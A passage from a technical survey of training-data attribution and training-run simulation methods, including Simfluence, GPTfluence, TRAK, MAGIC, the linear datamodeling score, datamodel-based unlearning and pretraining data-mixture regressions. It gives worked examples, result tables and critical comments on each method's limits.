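| 3 | P | 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Training on P lowers the loss by 1.8 at step 1 and by only 0.8 at step 3. Skipping P at step 1 would raise the final loss by 0.9, and skipping it at step 3 would raise the loss by 0.8, but skipping it both times would raise the loss by 2.6. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies the effect of skipping an example at a single step, which it calls the trajectory-specific leave-one-out error. As with the two frog photographs, these single-step effects can greatly understate how much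 the model depends on P.

If A were 1 for every example, each step on P would lower the loss by the same amount. At 1.8 per step, the loss would be 0.2 after step 3, and one more step on P would make it negative, which is impossible. A simulator with every A set to 1 is additive: it predicts the final loss by taking the starting loss and adding each example's B once for every time the model saw that example. This is a linear datamodel with counts in place of zeros and ones. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions also amount to additive simulators, up to a change of scale.

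The order of the batches affects the predicted final loss only if the simulator includes both additive and multiplicative effects. With both, the sequence P, P, Q ends at a loss of 1.1, while Q, P, P ends at 1.25. With only one kind, reordering the same batches would change only the losses along the way.

### Learning the effects from recorded runs

Fitting the simulator requires records of each batch from past runs, and of the target's loss before and after at least some of the steps. A ridge regression on these records estimates the A's and B's. If every batch contains one example, the estimate for P uses only the steps on P. The regression then fits a line that predicts the loss after each of those steps from the loss before it, with slope A and intercept B. The method needs no gradients or access to the model's parameters, but it requires evaluating every target many times during training.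 Measuring the loss at fewer steps requires more runs or more passes through the data.

When a batch contains more than one example, the simulator adds their A's. In a batch of four examples that have no effect on the target, the A's must therefore average 0.25 for the loss to stay the same. A simulator fitted to batches of four can't predict a run with batches of eight unless its parameters are rescaled.

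Guu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, T0 with three billion parameters and a version of T5, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), choosing a plausible continuation (COPA), and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande). Each run on RTE or COPA used 64 random examples from a pool of 100, in random order, and lasted 64 steps. Runs on Winogrande used 1,024 of 1,536 examples and lasted 384 steps. For each combination of task, model and fine-tuning method, they recorded 32 runs. They used 20 to fit the simulators, two to choose the penalty and ten for testing.

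The table shows the results for T0 when fine-tuning changed only a small share of its parameters. The error is the mean squared error over all steps and targets. The rank correlation is between predicted and actual final losses across targets.

| Method | Error, COPA | Rank correlation, COPA | Error, RTE | Rank correlation, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
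| TracIn, every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Additive effects only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative effects only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Both effects | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracIn did worse even though the researchers rescaled its predictions using the actual losses of the test runs. It differs from the additive simulator mainly because it estimates each change in loss from gradients, while the simulator learns from the changes that occurred. On COPA, this difference accounts for more than half of TracIn's error.

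In the other five combinations, where fine-tuning changed all the parameters, the full simulator's rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Including both effects gave the lowest error in all seven combinations, though sometimes by only a small margin. For T0 on RTE with all parameters changing, the error was 6.7 with a standard deviation of 14.8 across test runs, so the simulator must have failed badly on at least one run.

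The rank correlation here compares different targets within one training run, while the linear datamodeling score compares the outputs for one target across many training subsets. A simulator could therefore get a high rank correlation by learning which targets are hard, even if it misjudged how the training data affect them. A baseline that predicts each target's average recorded loss at each step would show how much of the score comes from this, but the paper's comparisons don't include one.

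### Estimating the effects from text

Because a Simfluence simulator has separate parameters for every training example, it can't predict a run that includes an example missing from the recorded runs. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, remove this restriction with GPTfluence. A small pretrained text encoder turns each training example and each target into a vector. GPTfluence multiplies these vectors by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results:

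Aᵢ = ⟨Wᵀhᵢ, Uᵀh⟩

where hᵢ is the vector for training example i, h is the vector for the target, and W and U are the learned matrices. A second pair of matrices gives Bᵢ. The encoder stays fixed, and one simulator can serve every target, including new ones. GPTfluence can also use several of the target's previous losses instead of only the last one, but this helped little, and the main results use one.

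The researchers recorded 352 runs with Pythia models of six sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In 160 of these runs, they fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on a single dataset. In the rest, they trained models of every size on a mixture of tasks with written instructions. The table shows average results on five tasks for the three largest models in the mixed-task runs, with five held-out test runs per model.

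| Model size | Error, TracIn | Error, Simfluence | Error, GPTfluence | Rank correlation, TracIn | Rank correlation, Simfluence | Rank correlation, GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.413 | 0.770 | 0.093 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 1 billion | 0.840 | 0.537 | 0.055 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 2.8 billion | 2.342 | 0.933 | 0.066 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

GPTfluence had much lower errors than the other two methods. Simfluence had a larger error than TracIn for the smallest of these models, so it doesn't always predict more accurately than gradient-based methods. On the translation task, even TracIn had rank correlations of 0.96 to almost 1. The losses probably changed so little during training that the final ranking was nearly the same as the initial one, which every simulator receives as input.

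The gap between the two simulators was smaller in the single-dataset runs. GPTfluence had an average error of 0.015, compared with 0.026 for Simfluence, and their rank correlations were almost the same (0.933 and 0.931). Their average errors were nearly equal when they predicted BLEU, a score for how closely generated text matches a reference. Sharing parameters between examples probably helps more in the mixed-task runs because those runs draw on a larger pool of examples.

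The main reason to use text is to handle new data, but the results on new data are much weaker. The next table covers fine-tuning on RTE alone or WebNLG alone. In WebNLG, the model turns structured data into sentences. The first row comes from the main experiment.

| New to the simulator | Error, RTE | Rank correlation, RTE | Error, WebNLG | Rank correlation, WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
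| Training examples | 0.346 | 0.91 | 1.251 | 0.89 |
| Targets | 0.351 | −0.02 | 0.403 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.984 | −0.05 | 0.886 | 0.19 |

With new training examples, the simulator still ranked familiar targets well, but its error was about ten times as large on RTE and over a hundred times as large on WebNLG. It could hardly rank new targets. In the mixed-task runs, when the training examples were new, the rank correlation was −0.08 on RTE and 0.36 on WebNLG. These results don't support the abstract's claim of robust generalization to unseen training data.

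Chai and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a set of movie reviews and tried to find the wrong ones with GPTfluence. They ranked the examples by their estimated multiplicative effect on themselves, which found the wrong labels about as well as choosing at random and slightly less well than TracIn. But correcting the labels in GPTfluence's order improved test accuracy more than correcting them in TracIn's order or in random order.

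### Curricula that someone chooses

Apart from GPTfluence's tests on new data, both studies tested their simulators on runs much like the recorded ones, with random subsets of the same pool of examples and the same batch size. But people usually want a simulator to predict an unusual run, such as one that goes from easy examples to hard ones or leaves out a whole group of examples.

Neither simulator uses the step number or the learning rate as an input. In the GPTfluence runs, the learning rate fell steadily toward zero, so the same example would have changed the model less near the end than at the start. The fitted effects average over early and late positions, which works reasonably well when the order is random, since every example is sometimes early and sometimes late. If someone deliberately puts an example first, the simulator would probably underestimate its effect, even if it predicts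 well for random orders.

The formula also updates each target's loss independently, using the current loss as its only information about what the model has already learned. Suppose the target's loss is 2.2 in two models, one that has just trained on P and one that has trained on something unrelated. The simulator predicts that training on P next would help both equally, although the first model has already seen it. It predicts a smaller benefit from repeating P only because the loss is lower, and it would predict the same reduction for a completely different example that is as helpful as P.

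It also can't represent the combined effect of facts that are useful only together, as Guu and colleagues acknowledge. The first fact may not change the target's loss, but it determines how much the second one helps. Surrogates that ignore the order of training examples can include such interactions.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, take another approach. They argue that a network trained to predict a model's parameters from the order of its data would have too few recorded runs to learn from. Their method, FUT, instead trains the model once and saves its parameters after every batch. It then calculates how each batch would have changed the model at each saved point. To estimate the result of a new order, it follows that order step by step:

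γₜ₊₁ = γₜ − η · [ Γ(θₜ, B) + (γₜ − θₜ) · ∇Γ(θₜ, B) ]

Here θₜ stands for the saved parameters at step t, γₜ for the estimated parameters under the new order, B for the next batch in that order, η for the learning rate and Γ for the optimizer's update. The last term corrects for the difference between the two sets of parameters, and a second version also corrects for curvature.

FUT estimates all of the model's parameters, so it can in principle capture how training on one batch changes the effect of a later one. Its approximation should get worse as the new order takes the model further from the saved run. FUT also requires a lot of computation up front, because T batches and T saved points require T² gradient calculations. With 1,000 batches, that is as many as in 1,000 ordinary training runs, so FUT saves computation only when it is used to compare more orders than there are batches.

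All of these methods take the sequence of batches as given. In reinforcement learning, a model's early training affects which data it collects later, so simulating a change to an early batch would also require predicting the later batches. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) addresses this dependence.

### Predicting runs from a description of the data

Some recent methods predict training outcomes from a summary of the dataset instead of its individual examples. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) uses past runs on other datasets to predict how validation error will change during training, given the training setup and descriptive features of the dataset. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts the result of fine-tuning before the full run starts, using features such as the dataset's size and the variety of its vocabulary. These methods can help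 someone decide whether a run is worthwhile, but a summary can't show which examples affect a particular target.

In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) treat records of past runs as a table and use TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, to fill in the missing results. In one test, the table contained loss curves for small language models trained on different data recipes, and TabPFN predicted the curves of models with 750 million to one billion parameters. Its average error was 0.013, compared with 0.023 for XGBoost, a standard method for tables. The error was nearly eight times as large without information about which recipe a model used. However, the table included smaller models trained on every recipe, so the test doesn't show whether TabPFN can predict the effect of a new recipe.

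In a separate test of new data mixtures, TabPFN and several simple formulas predicted the hidden results for one mixture from its share of each kind of text. For mixtures of five kinds of text, TabPFN's error was roughly 20–40% lower than the best formula's, but the formulas did better for mixtures of two kinds.

Li and Liu also made predictions for a public training run of a language model with about 535 billion parameters. They fixed these predictions on 25 August 2026, when the run was less than 4% complete. Over the next 14 measurements, up to about 15% of the run, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law. Most of this accuracy came from including five early measurements of the run. Without them, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's.

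Early losses were similarly informative in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, description and code. Repeating the last observed value scored 0, and a perfect forecast scored 1. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that saw only the early losses. The descriptions were more useful for the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best language model scored 0.43 and curve fitting scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

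## Cheaper estimates of datamodels, checked by retraining

Some attribution methods estimate the effects of training examples from gradients, without mass retraining. To test such a method, researchers train a few hundred networks on random subsets of the training set, as they would to fit a datamodel, and compare the networks' outputs with the method's predictions. The test takes far fewer networks than fitting a datamodel because it only has to measure accuracy, not estimate tens of thousands of weights. *TRAK* turned this comparison into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is now a standard measure of attribution methods.

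### Calculating the score

To calculate the LDS for one target, researchers draw random training subsets of the same size, retrain networks on each, and add up a method's scores for the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs on the target. Researchers then average the LDS over many targets.

Suppose a method gives training images A, B, C and D scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The table compares its predictions with made-up margins for five subsets of two images each.

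| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Average margin after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

With m subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale TRAK's predictions to plot them against actual losses, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

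The tests in *TRAK* used 100 random halves of each training set, with five networks per half, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 targets.

### The highest score a perfect method could get

Even a method that predicted the average output for every subset exactly would score below 1, because an average over five networks still contains noise from the random seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the effect of using R networks per subset:

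measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance of the output between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation with unlimited subsets, and rank correlation behaves similarly. The table shows the median estimated λ for three tasks and the highest scores the formula allows for those values. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

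| Task and model | λ | Highest score, one network per subset | Highest score, five networks per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9-layer ResNet | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Seeds probably matter less in the two text tasks because every run starts from the same pretrained model. An LDS of 0.4 is therefore a better result on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI.

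The best possible score also depends on the subsampling fraction α. If the effects of training examples add up, the variance between subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), so it is about 25 times smaller when subsets contain 99% of the data than when they contain half. If the seed noise stayed the same, λ for CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a perfect method would score only about 0.23 with five networks per subset.

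Using few subsets makes the score noisy and biases it downward. For normally distributed outputs and a true score of 0.3, the expected estimate is about 0.24 with four subsets and 0.297 with 100. Averaging over thousands of targets reduces the noise but not the bias. Vary and colleagues correct for both this bias and the noise from random seeds. On CIFAR-10, their bias correction made the score from 32 subsets as accurate as an uncorrected score from 96. By estimating the seed noise from two networks per subset, they also reproduced the usual five-network score with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

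### TRAK: gradients from a few networks

TRAK treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. Under this approximation, training a classifier becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians already have a good formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on a random half of the data.
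2. For each example, calculate the gradient of the log-odds of the correct class, and compress it with a random projection (to 20,000 numbers for CIFAR-10).
3. Calculate a score for each training example with the formula below.
4. Repeat with other networks and average the results.
5. For tasks with many classes, shrink the scores toward zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

The score of training example i for target x is

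φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(x) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the target and the training example, Φ is the table of all the training examples' gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to example i's correct label. An example gets a high score if its gradient is similar to the target's and the network is still unsure of its label. The middle term gives less weight to directions that many training examples share.

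*TRAK* compares the method with datamodels fitted by regression. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10.

| Task | Networks for TRAK | LDS, TRAK | Networks for datamodels | LDS, datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.1445 |

TracIn and influence functions scored below 0.12 on every task where the TRAK paper reports them. The table shows that TRAK needs much less computation than datamodels, but not that it is more accurate than a well-fitted datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 networks for CIFAR-10 at α = 50%, and the TRAK paper notes that datamodels can outperform TRAK when they are fitted using more networks.

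Seed noise explains only a small part of TRAK's low scores. Vary and colleagues used the same training setup for CIFAR-10, so we can divide TRAK's score of 0.271 by the highest possible score, 0.77. This gives about 0.35, still far from 1.

TRAK also ranks individual training images quite differently from a datamodel. Among images with nonzero datamodel weights, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 when TRAK used 100 networks. But when the researchers used each method to choose training images whose removal would flip a prediction, TRAK with 100 networks did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks.

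Another removal test used mT5-small, a small language model, fine-tuned on short texts that state facts. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But retraining without the texts TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the texts labeled as stating the facts. The model may have learned some answers by combining other texts or picking up patterns in their wording.

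*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and attributes much of its error to the linear approximation. The approximation still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, but compressing the gradients too far can remove that separation. The formal results apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most deep networks.

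### MAGIC: differentiating through one training run

MAGIC takes the approximation that Broderick and colleagues use for regressions and applies it to a whole training run. It attaches a weight to each training example's loss and works backward through all the training steps to calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight. Adding up these derivatives for a set of examples predicts the effect of deleting the set.

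After random deletions of 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's score fell as deletions grew toward 20% of the data, because the derivatives are accurate only for small changes to the full training set. The comparison included TRAK and the influence-function method EK-FAC, but not datamodels fitted by regression.

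We can't compare MAGIC's 0.96 with TRAK's 0.271 directly, because the tests measure different things. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in their single-model setting, where the outputs contain no seed noise, while a classical datamodel predicts an average over seeds. By the rough calculation above, no method could score 0.96 on CIFAR-10 after 1% deletions if the seeds varied and each average covered only five networks. A fixed run also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because TRAK averages over several networks and so can't capture how a particular one responds. One could estimate the classical datamodel's average by running MAGIC with many seeds and averaging the predictions, but each seed would require more compute.

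For each target, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as one training run. This is modest for a single prediction, but covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many targets at once.

The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights change the derivatives only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. A simpler solution is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but the method then ignores the effects of data used earlier.

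### Unlearning by datamodel matching

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of some training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many methods train the model to do worse on the deleted examples, but the right point to stop is unknown, because a network trained without a deleted photograph might still classify it correctly if the remaining data contains similar ones.

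Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use datamodels to estimate where to stop. For each input, they calculate

desired output = current output − sum of the datamodel weights of the deleted examples

Suppose a deleted photograph has a margin of 6. If its datamodel gives a weight of 3 to the photograph itself and 1 to a deleted near-duplicate, the desired margin is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2. Datamodel matching then fine-tunes the network to produce the desired outputs on the deleted examples and a sample of the remaining ones.

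They tested it on CIFAR-10 and Living17 by comparing 100 unlearned networks with 100 networks retrained without the deleted images. For each image, they measured how much the distribution of margins differed between the two groups. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining, while earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the network unchanged. In a version that used the retrained networks' actual outputs as targets, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas partial retraining needed over 60% to do as well on the deleted images. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as actual ones.

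The match was imperfect for some of the remaining training images and some validation images. The differences were largest on the remaining training images, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

The reported savings in computation exclude fitting the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step. Training 10,000 networks on half the data each takes about as much computation as 5,000 full training runs, so datamodels fitted to those networks would save computation only after thousands of deletion requests. Replacing these datamodels with TRAK cut the computation needed for estimation by a factor of 1,000 and gave worse but still useful results.

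### What a high score can miss

The unlearning experiments also show that a better LDS does not always make a method more useful. As Georgiev and colleagues increased the number of networks behind their datamodels from 1,000 to 40,000, the LDS kept rising but the quality of unlearning began to level off. They suggest this is because the LDS tests predictions on random subsets like those used to fit the datamodels, while unlearning removes small groups that aren't random.

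Random deletions can also hide errors. Georgiev and colleagues could predict the retrained outputs equally well using only each image's weight on itself when the deleted images were random, but they also needed the weights between different images when the deleted images were related. For example, with both frog photographs in the training set, the derivative for each is zero, so MAGIC would predict no loss from deleting both. But a random 1% deletion removes both in only about one in 10,000 subsets, so this mistake would barely affect the LDS.

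Adding up fixed scores also leaves out interactions, as in the four-group example from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. If the output isn't additive, this limits how well any such method can predict it, even without seed noise. For the frog photographs at p = 0.5, the best linear fit explains two thirds of the variance, so no sum of fixed scores can have a correlation with the output above about 0.82.

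*Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises a related objection to the LDS for image generators. If over half of the training pictures of faces include glasses, many pictures with glasses will remain after half of the data is removed, and the model's ability to draw glasses may drop sharply only after more data is removed. The paper describes the LDS as removing the most influential half of the data, but the standard version removes a random half. That would leave even more pictures with glasses, so the objection still applies.

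Another common complaint is that retraining takes too much compute. *Concept-TRAK* estimates that training one minimally useful text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so a test with 64 models would take over 500. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) considers retraining-based measures too compute-intensive for choosing an attribution method's settings in practice.

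Researchers use the LDS on language models too, mostly by fine-tuning small ones. On GPT-2 small with WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC averaged over ten models, close to the 0.468 that others had reported for the same setup. Each run only fine-tuned a pretrained model on half of 4,656 pieces of text, so the result is weak evidence of how well EK-FAC would trace a model's behavior to its pretraining data. Testing that directly would require pretraining the model again on many subsets of the data.

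## Retraining-based surrogates for language model pretraining

Pretraining a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, an approximation that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues use in *DataDecide* (2025). A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks for their CIFAR-10 datamodels at α = 50%. Training the one-billion-parameter model that many times would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2 × 10²⁵ that the research organization Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

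Researchers save computation by predicting the effects of whole sources of text instead of single documents, by retraining much smaller models, or by estimating each document's effect from gradients. Many studies combine these approaches. All of them extrapolate to larger models, and researchers can afford only a few full-size training runs to check the results.

### Regression on the mixture of sources

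Pretraining text usually comes from several sources, or domains, such as web pages, computer code and academic papers. The mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source. To learn how the mixture affects a large model, researchers train many small proxy models on different mixtures, record their losses and fit a regression that predicts loss from the shares, which take the place of the inclusion vector in a datamodel.

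The shares add up to one, so raising one source's share means lowering others. As with image subsets of a fixed size, the regression can determine only the differences between its weights, not their overall level.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, applied this to 17 sources from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random mixtures, some nearly even and others dominated by one source, with larger shares on average for sources that have more text.
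2. Train 512 proxy models with one million parameters each, on one billion tokens.
3. Fit a regression that predicts a model's loss on the Pile's web pages from its mixture.
4. Predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures and average the 100 best.
5. Train the large model on this average mixture.

By the formula above, the 512 proxies took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 2% of the computation for training one billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. To check the predictions, Liu and colleagues did 64 training runs of that larger size on new mixtures, which took about 3,000 times as much computation as all the proxies combined. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual losses.

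| Regression | 1 million parameters | 60 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| LightGBM | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.971 |

LightGBM combines many decision trees, so it can represent both diminishing returns from a single source and interactions between sources. The comparison doesn't show which of these two explains the difference.

The high correlations are partly due to the wide range of mixtures, since a model that has seen almost no web text will do badly at predicting it. Choosing between two good mixtures is harder, but the mixture the regression chose produced a lower loss than any of the 64 others.

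The gain on benchmarks was smaller. A billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 47.3% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for the shares that the Pile's creators picked by hand. DoReMi, an earlier method that adjusts the shares while training a proxy, scored 46.8% and used about ten times as much computation to find its mixture. Training on the Pile's web pages alone also scored 46.8%, so most of the improvement over the hand-picked shares could be achieved without any regression.

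The remaining half a point could be partly chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some datasets, repeated billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to two points on most benchmarks, though averaging over 14 benchmarks reduces this noise. Liu and colleagues also trained seven-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens, and their mixture beat the hand-picked one on most tasks.

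With a fixed budget, training more proxies improved predictions more than training each proxy for longer. Predictions from 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each were better than those from 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each. The researchers also treated 100 websites as separate sources and trained 1,000 proxies. The LightGBM predictions had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the losses of 60-million-parameter models, but the researchers did not test these predictions on larger models.

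### Formulas for the effect of a mixture

A regression needs fewer proxies if researchers know the approximate shape of the relationship. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this formula for the loss on one kind of text:

L = c + k · e^(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + t_M r_M)

Here r₁ to r_M are the shares of the M sources, c is the part of the loss that no mixture removes, and k and the t's are fitted constants. A source with a more negative t helps more. Subtracting c from the loss and taking the logarithm gives a linear function of the shares, much as the log-odds were linear in Saunshi and colleagues' example with 20 related photographs.

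The formula builds in diminishing returns. Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 2e^(−3r), where r is the share of code in the training data. Raising the share from 0 to 10% lowers the loss by 0.52, but raising it from 50% to 60% lowers the loss by only 0.12.

Ye and colleagues tested the formula by training models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitting it to 24 of them and predicting the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for the loss on code and under 0.01 for the losses on books and web pages. Guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.88 for code and 0.10 to 0.13 for the other two.

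To predict losses for a large model, they first fit ordinary scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more training steps and more parameters. They use these laws to extrapolate each mixture's loss to the large model's size, then fit the mixing formula to the extrapolated losses. A billion-parameter model trained on the predicted best mixture for 100 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained 48% longer on the default mixture of RedPajama, another public collection.

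This method needs much more computation than RegMix. According to *Chameleon* (2025), it uses 20 mixtures for each of four proxy sizes. *An empirical discovery of predictable mixture-loss relationships*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that the proxies had 70 to 410 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. If all 80 runs were that long, they took about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, almost six times as many as the final run. The better mixture saved only about half a final run's worth of extra training. The method therefore saves computation only if the mixture is also useful for much larger models or for many models.

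The two studies also reached different conclusions about web text. Liu and colleagues found it the most useful source, while Ye and colleagues' best mixture reduced it from 82% to 37.5% and raised academic papers from 4.5% to 25%. Their different goals probably explain much of this. Liu and colleagues minimized the loss on web pages because that loss tracked benchmark scores most closely, whereas Ye and colleagues minimized the loss on the whole Pile, which includes many papers and a lot of code.

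*Chameleon* shows the trade-off in a 684-million-parameter model trained with Ye and colleagues' shares. This model predicted academic papers and code better than one trained with *Chameleon*'s own mixture, but predicted books and web pages worse. A regression can find the best mixture only for a target that someone has chosen.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Aioli* that several methods for choosing mixtures amount to minimizing the average loss under an assumed formula. They found that existing methods often set the formula's constants inaccurately, which explained those methods' inconsistent results. Their own method estimates the constants and adjusts the mixture while the large model trains, so it depends less on extrapolating from short runs.

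### Mixtures for larger models and longer runs

RegMix assumes that a mixture that is better than another for a small model is also better for a large one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* instead fits formulas that include the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the proportions of the mixture, and tests them on language, image and multimodal models. One of these formulas adds the effect of the mixture to the effect of scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this formula also effectively assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays nearly the same at every size.

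*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that sources compete for a model's limited capacity, which is a reason to expect the ranking to change. A small model that learns more about chemistry may learn less about law, while a larger model has room for both. The paper derives a new formula from this idea and compares it with alternatives, including RegMix and Ye and colleagues' formula, by training new models on the mixture that each predicts to be best. It reports that its own formula's mixture gave the lowest perplexity in all four settings. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

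*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested its predicted mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, about 1.2 billion of them active for each token. It reports higher benchmark accuracy than other methods achieved with more computation. The comparison covers only a few alternatives, so it can't rule out a better mixture at that size.

Repeated text causes another problem for small proxies. Suppose a source contains two billion tokens and makes up 20% of the mixture. A proxy trained on one billion tokens uses only a tenth of the source. A model trained on 100 billion tokens uses 20 billion from it, which is ten full passes. The proxies therefore can't show whether the tenth pass is still useful.

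A simple precaution is to limit each source's share to κ times its natural share of the text. *LinMix* (2026) gives the resulting limit on repetition:

number of passes through any source ≤ κ · (tokens in the training run) / (tokens in the whole collection)

*RegMix* sets κ so that the large model never repeats training data. This keeps the proxies and the large model comparable, but it also rules out mixtures that would benefit from repeating a small, useful source.

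Developers also add and split sources while they work on a model, which would normally require training a new set of proxies. *Olmix* (2026) converts the old mixtures to the new list of sources and trains only enough extra proxies to cover the change. In one series of updates, which added code and then divided it into 15 programming languages, the total ranged from 76 to 272 proxies depending on the method. *Olmix* uses nearly the same formula as Ye and colleagues but leaves out k. The formula can still fit the same curves because the shares add up to one, so doubling k has the same effect as adding log 2 to every t.

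### Merging separately trained models

Another approach is to train one model per source and combine the models instead of the data. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) averages the models' predictions, weighting each model by its source's share of the mixture. A perfect model trained on the mixture would predict the same weighted average if every source contained the same contexts. Real sources contain different contexts, so the paper uses the averaged model's loss only as an extra input to a regression fitted to a small number of models trained on actual mixtures. In experiments with models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, this worked better than other regression methods.

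*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to approximate many data ablations by averaging models' parameters. A data ablation is an experiment that compares models trained with and without some of the data. Na and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and books, then continued training copies of it, each on a different block of text. Most blocks contained academic papers from one field and period. To estimate the result of training on a set of blocks, they averaged the parameters of the corresponding copies and measured the merged model's perplexity.

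They checked this by training the starting model on each set of blocks. The table gives correlations between estimated and actual perplexity on nine outside collections of text. The simpler estimate in the third column averages the perplexities of the separate copies instead of merging the copies.

| Training text | Sets tested | Average of separate perplexities | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
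| Two blocks of papers | 50 | 0.819 | 0.961 |
| Three blocks of papers | 50 | 0.799 | 0.951 |
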